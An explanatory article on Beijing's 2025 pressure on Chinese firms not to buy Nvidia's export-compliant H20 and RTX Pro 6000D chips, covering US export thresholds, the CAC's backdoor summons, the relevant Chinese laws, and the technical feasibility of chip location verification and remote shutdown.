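# Beijing's 2025 campaign against buying Nvidia's China-compliant chips

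## The chips Nvidia made for China and why firms wanted them

Between July and October 2025, the Chinese government steered the country's technology companies away from AI chips that the American company Nvidia had designed for them. Nvidia is the leading maker of AI chips, or accelerators, which do the parallel arithmetic needed to train AI models and run them for users (inference). US law kept its best chips out of China, so the company sold weaker ones there, chiefly the H20. In July, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown functions in the H20. Over the following weeks, officials told large firms to stop buying the H20 and a newer card, the RTX Pro 6000D. By October, customs teams were inspecting chip shipments at the ports.

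Washington blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Chinese firms had spent billions of dollars on the chip in the months before the block, but Beijing discouraged them from buying it just as it became available again. How much firms lost by going without the H20 depended on what they needed it for. It had about 15% of the power of Nvidia's H100 on the measure that US regulators used, but it was faster than the H100 for one very common kind of work.

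### How US rules produced a weaker chip

In August 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of the A100 and H100, Nvidia's strongest data-centre chips, according to the company's filing for the quarter to April 2026. In October, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-licensing arm, issued a general rule. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) controlled advanced computing chips, computers containing them, and goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. The bureau cited China's policy of military-civil fusion, which places civilian technology at the service of the armed forces, and the resources China had put into modernising its military.

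The 2022 limits applied only to chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the links, left the computing power largely unchanged, and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and the H800. According to the hardware site Guru3D, the A800's links run at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 600 for the ordinary A100.

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed that route a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which restricted chips with high computing power even if their links were slow. Responding to a commenter worried about lost trade, the bureau wrote that military-civil fusion had made it much harder to identify sales that would serve only civilian ends. That is an argument for restricting the chip itself, whoever the buyer is. Nvidia (2023) told investors that the new rule covered the A800 and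 H800 as well as the A100 and H100, along with the RTX 4090, a card for video games.

The effect on sales was quick. China had once accounted for as much as a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but by February 2024 its share was down to a mid-single-digit percentage (Fortune, 2024).

By then Nvidia had developed replacements. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, described three new products for China, the H20, L20 and L2, with samples ready and mass production about to start. SemiAnalysis wrote that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line" on peak performance and performance density, meaning arithmetic per unit of chip area.

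### Total processing performance

The US rules measure a chip's peak performance by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is the theoretical maximum number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Longer numbers need more circuitry, so multiplying by length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, the highest score counts.

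TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* lists 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H20:

148 × 16 = 2,368

At 8 bits the chip does twice as many operations, 296 trillion, and the product is again 2,368.

Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero in a model that engineers have thinned out for the purpose. TPP excludes this speedup, so the calculation uses half the listed rate, 989.5 trillion, and multiplies it by 16 to get a TPP of about 15,800. The H200, a later chip with the same arithmetic performance and better memory, has the same TPP.

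A chip that scores 4,800 or more is controlled whatever its other properties. The H100 scores more than three times that, and the H20 less than half. Nvidia stopped so far short because the 2023 rule also has a lower tier for data-centre chips, which starts at 2,400 for those whose performance density is high enough. The H20 scores 2,368.

The H20 is a poor chip by the official measure. It would take 6.7 H20s to match the peak arithmetic performance of one H100. Arithmetic is usually the bottleneck in training, so that ratio is a reasonable first estimate of the H20's actual disadvantage there.

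### Why the H20 was still useful

TPP leaves out memory, and for a chip that serves a finished model to users memory is often what counts. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. To produce each token for a single user, the chip has to read all of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, out of memory. It then does very little with each weight, a multiplication and an addition, and goes back to waiting for more data. The speed of writing therefore has a simple ceiling:

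tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model

A language model with 70 billion weights at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. If a chip reads all the weights from memory for each token, the H20, with memory bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes a second, can generate about 57 tokens a second. The H100, at 3.35 terabytes a second, can generate about 48. The H20 therefore generates text about a fifth faster, despite having 15% of the H100's computing power. SemiAnalysis found a similar lead, of more than 20%, in its own comparison of language-model inference.

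Both chips get their speed from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers and mount beside the processor. The RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation and server card from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, instead uses GDDR7, the kind of memory found on graphics cards. Nvidia published no formal specifications for the card, but Tom's Hardware, drawing on several sources, reported a bandwidth of about 1,398 gigabytes a second, enough for 20 tokens a second with the same model.

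That number is less certain than the others. A benchmark article, also in Tom's Hardware, put the card's bandwidth 14% below the unrestricted RTX Pro 6000's 1,790 or so gigabytes a second, which would make it roughly 1,550. Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips* describes a board with four fewer memory chips and a narrower path to the processor. The narrower path alone would account for the higher estimate, and the lower one fits if Nvidia also slowed the memory chips. The difference matters little to a buyer, because the card's ceiling is well under half the H20's at either 20 or 22 tokens a second.

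The table sets the four chips side by side. The H200 column follows Nvidia's product page, and the last row applies the division above.

| | H20 | RTX Pro 6000D | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Hopper | Blackwell | Hopper | Hopper |
| Designed for China | yes | yes | no | no |
| 16-bit operations per second, without sparsity | 148 trillion | not published | about 990 trillion | about 990 trillion |
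| TPP | 2,368 | not published | about 15,800 | about 15,800 |
| Memory | 96 GB HBM | 84 GB GDDR7 | 80 GB HBM | 141 GB HBM |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | about 1.4 TB/s (reported) | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| NVLink (direct link to other chips) | 900 GB/s | none | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Ceiling for one user, 70 GB model | 57 tokens/s | about 20 tokens/s | 48 tokens/s | 69 tokens/s |

The ceiling applies to one user on one chip, but commercial services process many users in a batch, so that each pass through the weights produces a token for every user. Total output rises with batch size until it reaches the limit set by the chip's computing speed. A 70-billion-weight model needs about 140 billion operations per token, so at 8 bits the H20 can produce at most about 2,100 tokens a second in total, which it reaches with a batch of roughly 37. The H100's limit is about 14,000. The H100 overtakes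 the H20 somewhere past forty simultaneous users and is far ahead with several hundred.

Memory capacity, however, favors the H20. Each conversation needs memory on top of what the model's weights take up. A 70-gigabyte model leaves 10 gigabytes free on an H100 and 26 on an H20, so a single H100 may run out of memory before it can benefit from its faster arithmetic. A test in Nvidia's (2023) data sheet for the H200 gives an idea of how much this matters. Running Meta's Llama 2 70B with prompts of about 2,000 tokens, one H100 handled a batch of 8 and one H200 a batch of 32. Large operators avoid this limit by splitting a model across several chips. The H20 is also well suited to that, because Nvidia left the links between its chips at the H100's full speed.

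Unlike writing the answer, reading the prompt is limited by arithmetic speed, because the chip can process all the words at once. A prompt of 2,000 tokens takes about 280 trillion operations on this model, which is nearly a second on an H20 at its theoretical peak and about a seventh of a second on an H100. A firm whose users paste in long documents would notice the difference. The division assumes that every token uses every weight. Many newer models use only a fraction of their weights at each step, so their true ceiling is higher on all four chips. In practice, though, no chip reaches its rated bandwidth.

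The H20 was good for serving models to moderate numbers of users at once but weak for training them. Chinese firms bought it in quantity, although they could also buy domestic chips, including Huawei's. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter that began in late January 2025, all in the roughly ten weeks before new US licensing rules stopped shipments. It said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth.

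### The ban, the reversal and the 15% share

The US government based its next restriction on memory and interconnect bandwidth, the H20's strong points, and not on TPP. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that exports to China would need a licence for the H20 and any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", in the company's wording as quoted by TipRanks. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and on 14 April they added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the Commerce Department had put the same restriction on the MI308, the comparable chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD. Nvidia eventually wrote off $4.5 billion for unsold H20s and the parts it had on order.

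The ban lasted about three months. In mid-July 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced during a visit to Beijing that the Trump administration would let H20 sales resume. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reported that Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more of the chips in China, and described the objections in Congress. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, feared that the chips would train models for the Chinese military. A group of senior Democratic senators conceded that the H20 fell short of Nvidia's best, but argued that such chips gave China capabilities that Chinese chips could not. Going by the specifications, the senators had the better argument, because the H20 is worst at training.

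Nvidia introduced the RTX Pro 6000D at the same time, and the April licence requirement probably explains the card's modest memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware put the export limit at 1.4 terabytes a second, just above the card's reported 1,398 gigabytes a second. The wording Nvidia disclosed in April does not include that figure. If the limit is correct, the higher estimate of the card's bandwidth, 1,550 gigabytes a second, is less likely to be right, because a card that fast would have needed a licence.

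To get export licences for the H20, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from chip sales in China. *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025) reported the deal, which also covered AMD, on 10 August, citing a person familiar with the matter. President Trump confirmed it the next day. He called the H20 "obsolete" and said the opening demand had been 20% until Huang bargained it down (Fortune, 2025).

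The German broadcaster DW dates the first export licences to Friday, 8 August 2025. Nvidia's later filings also give August, but Fortune (2025) put the start in July.

The US government never set out the revenue share in a legal text. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in late August that the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had published no regulation to require it. According to Fortune (2025), the company also warned that any request for a share of revenue could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors who did not have to pay. Nine months later Nvidia still described the arrangement as an expectation, now of "15% or more". So a Chinese firm considering an H20 order in August 2025 was dealing with a supplier whose permission to sell was weeks old and rested partly on an unwritten agreement. Washington had also shown in April that it could stop shipments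 without notice.

Unlike the chips Nvidia made for China, the H200 reached the Chinese market without any reduction in performance. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that the US would allow its sale to China in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' briefings. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law in January. The bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800. The earlier published rule did not limit memory bandwidth.

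To get a licence, the exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order, and that it will ship China no more than half as many chips of the same type as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country. Because Nvidia makes the chips abroad, they must enter the United States for this testing, which lets the government charge a 25% import tariff. Nvidia received its first licences, for small amounts, in February 2026, but the chips still had to get past Chinese officials.

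### The Chinese agencies and the order of events

Four Chinese bodies matter most. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data security, and it called Nvidia in for questioning. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planning agency and influences large investments such as data centres. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) makes policy for the electronics and telecommunications industries, including domestic chipmakers. The customs service inspects goods at the border. It had previously done little to stop chips if the importer had paid duty on them, according to the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*.

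The main events, from the American ban to the latest halt in shipments, run as follows:

- 9 April 2025: The US government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to export the H20 to China.
- Mid-July 2025: Nvidia announces that H20 sales can resume and introduces the RTX Pro 6000D.
- 31 July 2025: The CAC summons Nvidia over alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the H20.
- 8 to 11 August 2025: The US Commerce Department issues the first H20 licences, and Trump confirms the 15% revenue share.
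- Mid-September 2025: Regulators led by the CAC tell ByteDance, Alibaba and other firms to end their orders and tests of Nvidia products, as the Financial Times later reported.
- October 2025: The Financial Times reports that customs teams have spent several weeks checking chip shipments at major ports.
- 8 December 2025: Trump announces that approved Chinese customers may buy the H200.
- 15 January 2026: The US rule on case-by-case licences for the H200 takes effect.
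- February 2026: The US government grants the first H200 licences for named Chinese customers.
- 17 November 2026: Kress, by now interim chief executive, says that Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China after selling $2.4 billion of them in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

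## The July 2025 summons of Nvidia

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that it could sell the H20 in China again, the CAC summoned the company's representatives and posted a short statement on its website. In it, the regulator made three one-sentence claims against the H20, named three laws, and asked Nvidia to explain itself.

### Three claims

The CAC began by stating that serious security problems in Nvidia's computing chips had recently come to light. It did not describe the problems or say who had found them, and it referred to Nvidia's chips in general, naming the H20 only in its closing request. The official English version, by the state news agency Xinhua, was milder, saying that the chips "have been alleged to pose serious security risks" (carried by China Daily as *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*, 2025). The CAC's opening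 statement may not be a separate claim, since the only problems the CAC went on to mention are those in its next two sentences.

The second claim, that US lawmakers had called for advanced chips exported from the United States to carry tracking and location functions, is true. CGTN's *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025), from the state broadcaster's international channel, cited a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May, and Tang cited a similar one in the House of Representatives. Congress had passed neither. The claim is weak evidence about the H20, because lawmakers would have little need to demand a function that Nvidia's chips already performed. It is better evidence of what Washington might require in future chips.

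The CAC's third and most serious claim was that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. The CAC named no expert, cited no report and published no test. In *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025), the German technology site heise wrote that it could not tell which experts the CAC meant and knew of no confirmation. Alongside the claim, CGTN mentioned Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, who had said that much of the technology for tracking chips after their sale was already built into Nvidia's products. Foster may well be one of the experts the CAC had in mind, but the remark CGTN reported was about tracking and does not support the claim about remote shutdown.

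The word "mature" also leaves open whether the H20 contains the technology, since a company can have a well-developed method that it has not put into a particular product. Translations differ on this point. In the full English text in Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the experts describe Nvidia's technologies "for computing chips" as mature. In TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), which draws on Reuters, the chips themselves "have" them. *CX Briefing* (2025), from the Chinese business publisher Caixin Global, went further the same evening, reporting that the CAC had asserted a backdoor in the H20 because of tracking and shutdown technologies built into the chip, which is not quite what the CAC had written.

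The CAC asked Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20, in Geopolitechs' translation. Many English reports mentioned only the backdoors. Designers build backdoors on purpose, whereas a vulnerability is any flaw that an attacker can exploit, and most vulnerabilities are accidental. Nvidia could deny having built a backdoor, but no chipmaker can honestly promise that a product has no vulnerabilities, so the wider wording let the regulator keep the question open for as long as it liked.

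### What a summons is

The Chinese term for such a summons is *yuetan*, roughly an appointment to talk. Officials call in a company's managers, tell them what is wrong or might be wrong, and expect an answer. Chinese law does not normally treat the meeting as a penalty. The CAC has had written rules for such meetings with internet news services since 2015. Under those rules, as summarised in China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Interview of Entities Providing Internet News Information Services (2015)*, officials meet a company after a serious violation to give a warning, point out problems or order corrections. The rules did not cover Nvidia, which is not a news service, but they give a fair idea of how the CAC uses these meetings.

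Another agency, the State Administration for Market Regulation, sets out its steps more explicitly. According to ProMarket, it sends a reminder letter, then an interview notice, then a notice of investigation, and only then issues a penalty decision. In that sequence a summons is an early step, and the regulator can stop there. In *For Nvidia*, written the week of the meeting, the China policy analyst Chen (2025) gave the example of Walmart, which Chinese officials had summoned in March 2025 without taking further action.

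Anonymous sources close to the CAC also told Chen that the regulator was concerned about future risks, amid warnings that the United States might one day disable Nvidia's chips remotely, and wanted to use the meeting to warn Nvidia and other American chip firms. Their account matches the statement fairly well, because the regulator would not have needed to rely on what American lawmakers wanted and what American experts thought possible if it had found a working shutdown function in the H20.

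Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, posted a more general warning on the messaging app WeChat. The ministry said some foreign chips, devices and software might contain backdoors that let manufacturers switch on cameras or microphones, or collect data. It suggested that people in key confidential positions use domestic chips and operating systems.

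### What the three laws allow

The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law without giving article numbers. Geopolitechs identified the provisions on summonses, which are numbered here as they were in July 2025.

| Law | Article | When officials may act | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | 56 | They discover significant security risks in a network, or a security incident occurs | Summon the network operator's legal representative or the person chiefly responsible; the operator must correct the problem and remove the danger |
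| Data Security Law | 44 | They discover significant security risks in data processing | Summon the organisations or individuals concerned and require them to correct the problem |
| Personal Information Protection Law | 64 | They discover significant risks in the processing of personal information, or a security incident occurs | Summon the processor's legal representative or the person chiefly responsible, or require an outside compliance audit |

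None of these articles clearly applies to a chip supplier. Nvidia sells the H20, but its customers install it, run the networks and process the data. Each article also applies only if officials have discovered a significant risk or, under two of them, if an incident has occurred. The CAC did not disclose what it had discovered. Nvidia would have gained little by arguing the point with a regulator that could make its position much worse.

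Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law is a closer match because it deals with products. It applies to companies that do not promptly fix security defects, or do not promptly tell users and the authorities about them. Officials first issue a warning and order the company to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or if harm follows, they must fine it between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan, and fine the managers directly responsible between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The maximum corporate fine is about $70,000, which Nvidia took in from H20 sales about every minute and a half in early 2025, before the US ban.

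Under these articles, the government can ask questions, order corrections and impose small fines. It can shut a product out of part of the market on security grounds through a separate procedure, the cybersecurity review, which it set up in April 2020. Thirteen ministries and agencies take part, including the NDRC and the Ministry of State Security. If they believe a product affects or may affect national security, the Cybersecurity Review Office asks the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission for permission to open a review. If the product fails, operators of "critical information infrastructure", mainly government agencies and state-owned enterprises, can no longer buy it.

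The CAC had put similar pressure on the American memory-chip maker Micron. It opened a review of the company on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed. Some infrastructure operators had to remove Micron's chips from their supply chains. Private companies that the ruling did not bind also became very cautious, and Micron's Chinese revenue suffered. In 2024 the Cyber Security Association of China, an officially backed industry body, called for a review of Intel's products, but the government had taken no substantial action by the time of the Nvidia summons.

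Nvidia was not under review in July 2025, and Geopolitechs noted that Chinese officials had not used the term. But any customer who remembered Micron knew that a review could follow, and then restrictions on buying Nvidia's chips.

### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia responded on the day of the summons, according to *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* (Qian, 2025), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A spokesperson said cybersecurity was critically important to the company and that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them".

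Nvidia's denial covers the charge of remote shutdown, which is a form of control. It is less clear on tracking, since someone could estimate a chip's location without being able to operate it. The denial also does not cover accidental vulnerabilities, which the CAC had asked about too.

In early August Nvidia published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which extended its denial of backdoors to kill switches and spyware. It argued that nobody should build such controls into hardware, because hackers and hostile governments would find them. As an example it cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found flaws in it that could have let malicious parties tamper with the software. Nvidia also rejected a comparison with features that let owners locate or wipe their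 phones remotely, arguing that these are optional software features under the user's control.

In much of the post, Nvidia was arguing with Washington. It criticised the "pundits and policymakers" who proposed kill switches, the kind of people the CAC had cited against Nvidia. As long as they kept proposing them, Nvidia's denial could not settle the matter in Beijing. Nvidia published no independent test of the H20 with the post, so by then neither side had supported its case with technical evidence.

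### State media take up the charge

On 1 August, the day after the summons, news agencies reported that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper, had demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia. The text, which Reuters described as a commentary, was titled "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?" The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese State Media Also Pressures Nvidia to Submit Security Evidence* summarizes it. The writer called protecting cybersecurity "as important as defending national territory" and told Jensen Huang to act on his own words. The writer also warned that if a chip had a backdoor, electric cars might stop dead on the motorway or equipment might fail during remote surgery.

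The *People's Daily* commentary attacking Nvidia never appeared in the printed newspaper. According to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, it was a WeChat post by Meng Fanzhe, an editor on the paper's commentary page, with a video version in a chatty series for social media. Meng signed off as "your Party newspaper commentary guy" and did not use the formal byline "People's Daily commentator", which marks a text as the consensus of the leadership. David Bandurski, the project's director, compared the post to the attacks that the Party often leaves to the combative tabloid *Global Times* while its main newspaper stays restrained. The post was therefore a much weaker signal than the formal editorial some foreign reporters took it for, though it was still an attack by an official outlet on a named foreign company within a day of the summons.

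Some other coverage was more careful. CTILS's *Experts* (2025), a reprint of a *China Daily* article from the same day, quoted Pan Helin, a member of an MIIT expert committee. Pan called the summons normal international practice and said Nvidia would be digging its own grave if its chips really had backdoor risks. Xiang Ligang, the head of a telecommunications industry association, said tracking functions were technically feasible. Neither said the H20 had them.

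On 10 August, ten days after the CAC asked Nvidia for an explanation, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV went further. The account, Yuyuan Tantian, published an article on WeChat claiming that Nvidia's chips could achieve functions such as "remote shutdown" through a hardware backdoor. The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*, a Reuters report, mentions no evidence for this. The article also criticized the H20 on grounds unrelated to security, calling it technologically backward and bad for the environment. It ended by suggesting a boycott, saying that "as consumers, we certainly have the option not to buy it."

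### An inquiry without a published outcome

The CAC does not appear to have published a finding, closed the matter or imposed a penalty by early December 2026, sixteen months after the summons. In its quarterly report of August 2026, Nvidia said that the Chinese government had "publicly questioned" the H20, that the company had replied in public, and that it "will respond to any follow-up questions". The report's risk disclosures mention no ruling by the CAC, although they do cover a preliminary finding by China's market regulator, published on 15 September 2025, that Nvidia had broken the conditions on which China approved its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment.

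Nvidia has not mentioned a ruling, which is good evidence that there was no formal review or ban, because either would have mattered to investors. It is weaker evidence that there was no fine, because any fine would be capped at $70,000, too little for a company of Nvidia's size to have to report.

The CAC sometimes publishes its results. In July 2026 it announced the outcome of the first phase of an investigation into AI applications involving Huawei, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others, only three months after announcing the investigation itself, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026). In Nvidia's case, the CAC may have been satisfied, found nothing it could publish, or thought an open question more useful than an answer. The public record does not show which.

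The summons imposed no ban, and H20 sales remained legal. Chen expected them to stay strong, with Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek as likely buyers. But Nvidia later reported that the Chinese government had restricted the licensed sales and that the company had been unable to sell its H20 inventory.

It is hard to tell how much of this the summons caused, because officials were also contacting firms privately. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that the authorities had been sending firms notices against using the H20 for the past few weeks, a period that includes the summons. Nvidia says in its filings that the public questioning discouraged customers from buying. The company had a reason to stress that link, since the statement appears in a warning to investors about the harm done by American proposals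 for mandatory chip features.

The summons most plausibly gave the private notices a public justification. According to people who described the notices to Bloomberg, they were strongest on government and national security work, where a suspected backdoor matters most. A manager who bought H20s for such work after 31 July would have been ignoring a published warning from the country's internet regulator, and Nvidia had no ruling to prove the chip was safe.

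## Whether an H20 could be tracked or shut off from afar

The CAC's charge raises three technical questions: whether an H20 can be located remotely, whether it can be shut off remotely, and whether the chip, as Nvidia sold it, allows either without its owner's consent.

Engineers have shown that they can roughly locate a chip closely related to the H20 if its owner cooperates. A remote shutdown is possible in principle, but it would need functions that Nvidia has never documented in its chips. Nobody has published evidence that the H20 can be tracked or shut off without its owner's knowledge. Beijing had more reason to worry that the United States might one day make Nvidia add such capabilities.

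### Locating a chip by signal delay

GPS is a poor way to keep track of an AI chip. Satellite signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out, and they are too easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, recommends timing messages instead. The check runs as follows:

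1. A landmark, meaning a server at a known location, sends the chip a challenge, typically a fresh random number, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer built into it, and sends back the signed reply.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid one shows that this particular chip replied, and the fresh number shows that it replied just now.
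4. The landmark converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The conversion is simple:

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach the chip and return, the chip is within 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres of the sender. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the network equipment and the chip add delay.

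In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the institute, gave the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out mainland China, since even Hainan, the large island off the south coast, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A reply after 30 milliseconds means the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, a range that includes Malaysia and much of southern China. A slow line could also explain the delay, so the method can prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far from one. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. IAPS put the precision at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, which is often enough to identify a country but too coarse to find a building.

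This is an odd tool to use against the H20. American researchers designed it to catch chips smuggled into China, but Nvidia sold the H20 there legally. Washington worried about who in China would use the H20, and a measurement with an error of hundreds of kilometres cannot distinguish a military laboratory from a commercial cloud in the same city. The signature would reveal more than the timing because it identifies the individual chip. A seller with good records could notice if a chip sold to a firm in one province turned up in another, but someone would need landmarks in or near China to locate it that precisely.

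The technology has worked in a prototype on Nvidia's H100, which belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H20, according to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). The paper puts the cost of developing the firmware, the low-level program that runs on the chip, at under $1 million, and the cost of a landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also judged the method feasible in its September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, but warned that it had significant shortcomings that had received too little attention. The method works only if the chip is installed and online.

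Avellar and Grunewald list what manufacturers would still have to do, starting with a firmware update to give each chip a secret key for the purpose, store the key securely, and handle messages from the landmarks. This list is better evidence about the H20 than the prototype is, because it shows that more than a year after the CAC's summons, two researchers who wanted this feature on American chips still treated it as something for Nvidia to add.

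### What a remote shutdown would need

An H20 has no internet connection of its own. It sits in a server, receives its work from the server's main processor, and reaches the outside world only through networks that the owner runs. To shut it off remotely, an outsider would need a network path to that server, software there to pass the command to the chip, and firmware in the chip that recognises and executes it. The firmware would also have to check who sent the command, because otherwise anyone who learned it could shut off chips all over the world.

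A firmware update could also shut off the chip, using fewer parts. The manufacturer would program the update to stop the chip on a certain date or under a certain condition, with no further message needed. The chip would accept the update only if it carried the manufacturer's digital signature, and somebody would still have to install it.

A chip with an expiring licence runs only while the licence is valid, and the owner has to renew it periodically. If the licensor refuses, the chip stops working when the licence expires. The licensor doesn't need access to the data centre, so disconnecting the building from the internet doesn't protect the owner. But the requirement is almost impossible to hide from the owner, who has to obtain the renewals. Chinese firms have used H20s since 2024, and none has publicly reported that the chips need such renewals.

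Tracking and shutdown are separate functions, although the CAC mentioned them together. Researchers have proposed combining them. IAPS described "region locking", in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify its location, much as some printers reject ink cartridges from another region. A milder version would slow the links between chips until the owner explained why the location couldn't be verified. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a chip that determines its own location and limits its own operation in places under export controls.

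These ideas are part of a wider literature on governable chips, meaning chips with built-in ways to enforce rules on their use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists the main mechanisms, crediting 2024 work by Aarne, Fist and Withers and by Sastry and colleagues. Besides location verification and remote enforcement, the list includes limits on how chips can connect to each other, and multiparty control, in which several parties must each sign before a large training run can start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a more ambitious design, FlexHEG, which adds a secure processor to enforce such rules and protects it against tampering.

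The CAC may have had some of this work in mind when it cited American AI experts. If so, it misread the timing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements*, published in June 2025, rated ping-based tracking highly feasible but two to four years away. The CAC called Nvidia's technology mature the following month.

### What Nvidia's data-centre chips contain

Nvidia's chips have several of the parts that a tracking or shutdown system would use. The table lists each part's ordinary purpose and what a builder of such a system would still have to supply.

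| Feature | Ordinary purpose | Use for tracking or shutdown | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Keeps altered or hostile code off the chip | Lets Nvidia, and nobody else, approve code with a new function | The function itself, and someone to install it |
| Attestation | Proves that the chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered | Supplies the signed reply that a landmark needs | Landmarks, and software to pass on the challenge |
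| Management telemetry | Shows the operator temperature, power use and errors | Could carry information out of the building | A connection that the owner allows |

Attestation sounds the most suspicious of the three because the chip identifies itself to a remote service. In the version Nvidia describes for its newer chips, software on the owner's server requests measurements of the chip's current state. The chip signs them with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. The software then sends them to an Nvidia service, which compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. A bank renting chips in someone else's data centre might well require this check before loading customer data.

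These features are not a backdoor, which is a hidden function that lets an outsider reach or control a device without its owner's consent. Nvidia documents them, and the owner's own software activates them. They do give Nvidia a privileged position, because only Nvidia can sign code that the chip will run. That would be true even if its denial were entirely correct.

In an August 2025 post, Nvidia argued on engineering grounds against building kill switches into chips. It said secure systems use layers of protection so that no single failure can bring down the whole system, whereas a kill switch is a single point of failure by design. When researchers found Spectre and Meltdown, two processor vulnerabilities, governments and manufacturers rushed to fix them, and Nvidia saw no sense in creating another on purpose. It also objected that a hardwired control would be permanent, and compared it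 to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

This is a strong argument against compulsory kill switches, particularly for a company whose products run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. It is weak evidence that the H20 has no kill switch, because a good reason not to build one does not prove that nobody did. It also has less force against location checks, because a hacker who broke into a landmark network would learn roughly where some chips were, which is bad, but could not shut any of them down.

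### The Chip Security Act

Much of the CAC's concern stems from the Chip Security Act, an American bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises the bill's original terms. Chips in two controlled classes would need "chip security mechanisms" before export, such as export certificates, regular check-ins with a server, or software that authenticates the chip. Exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

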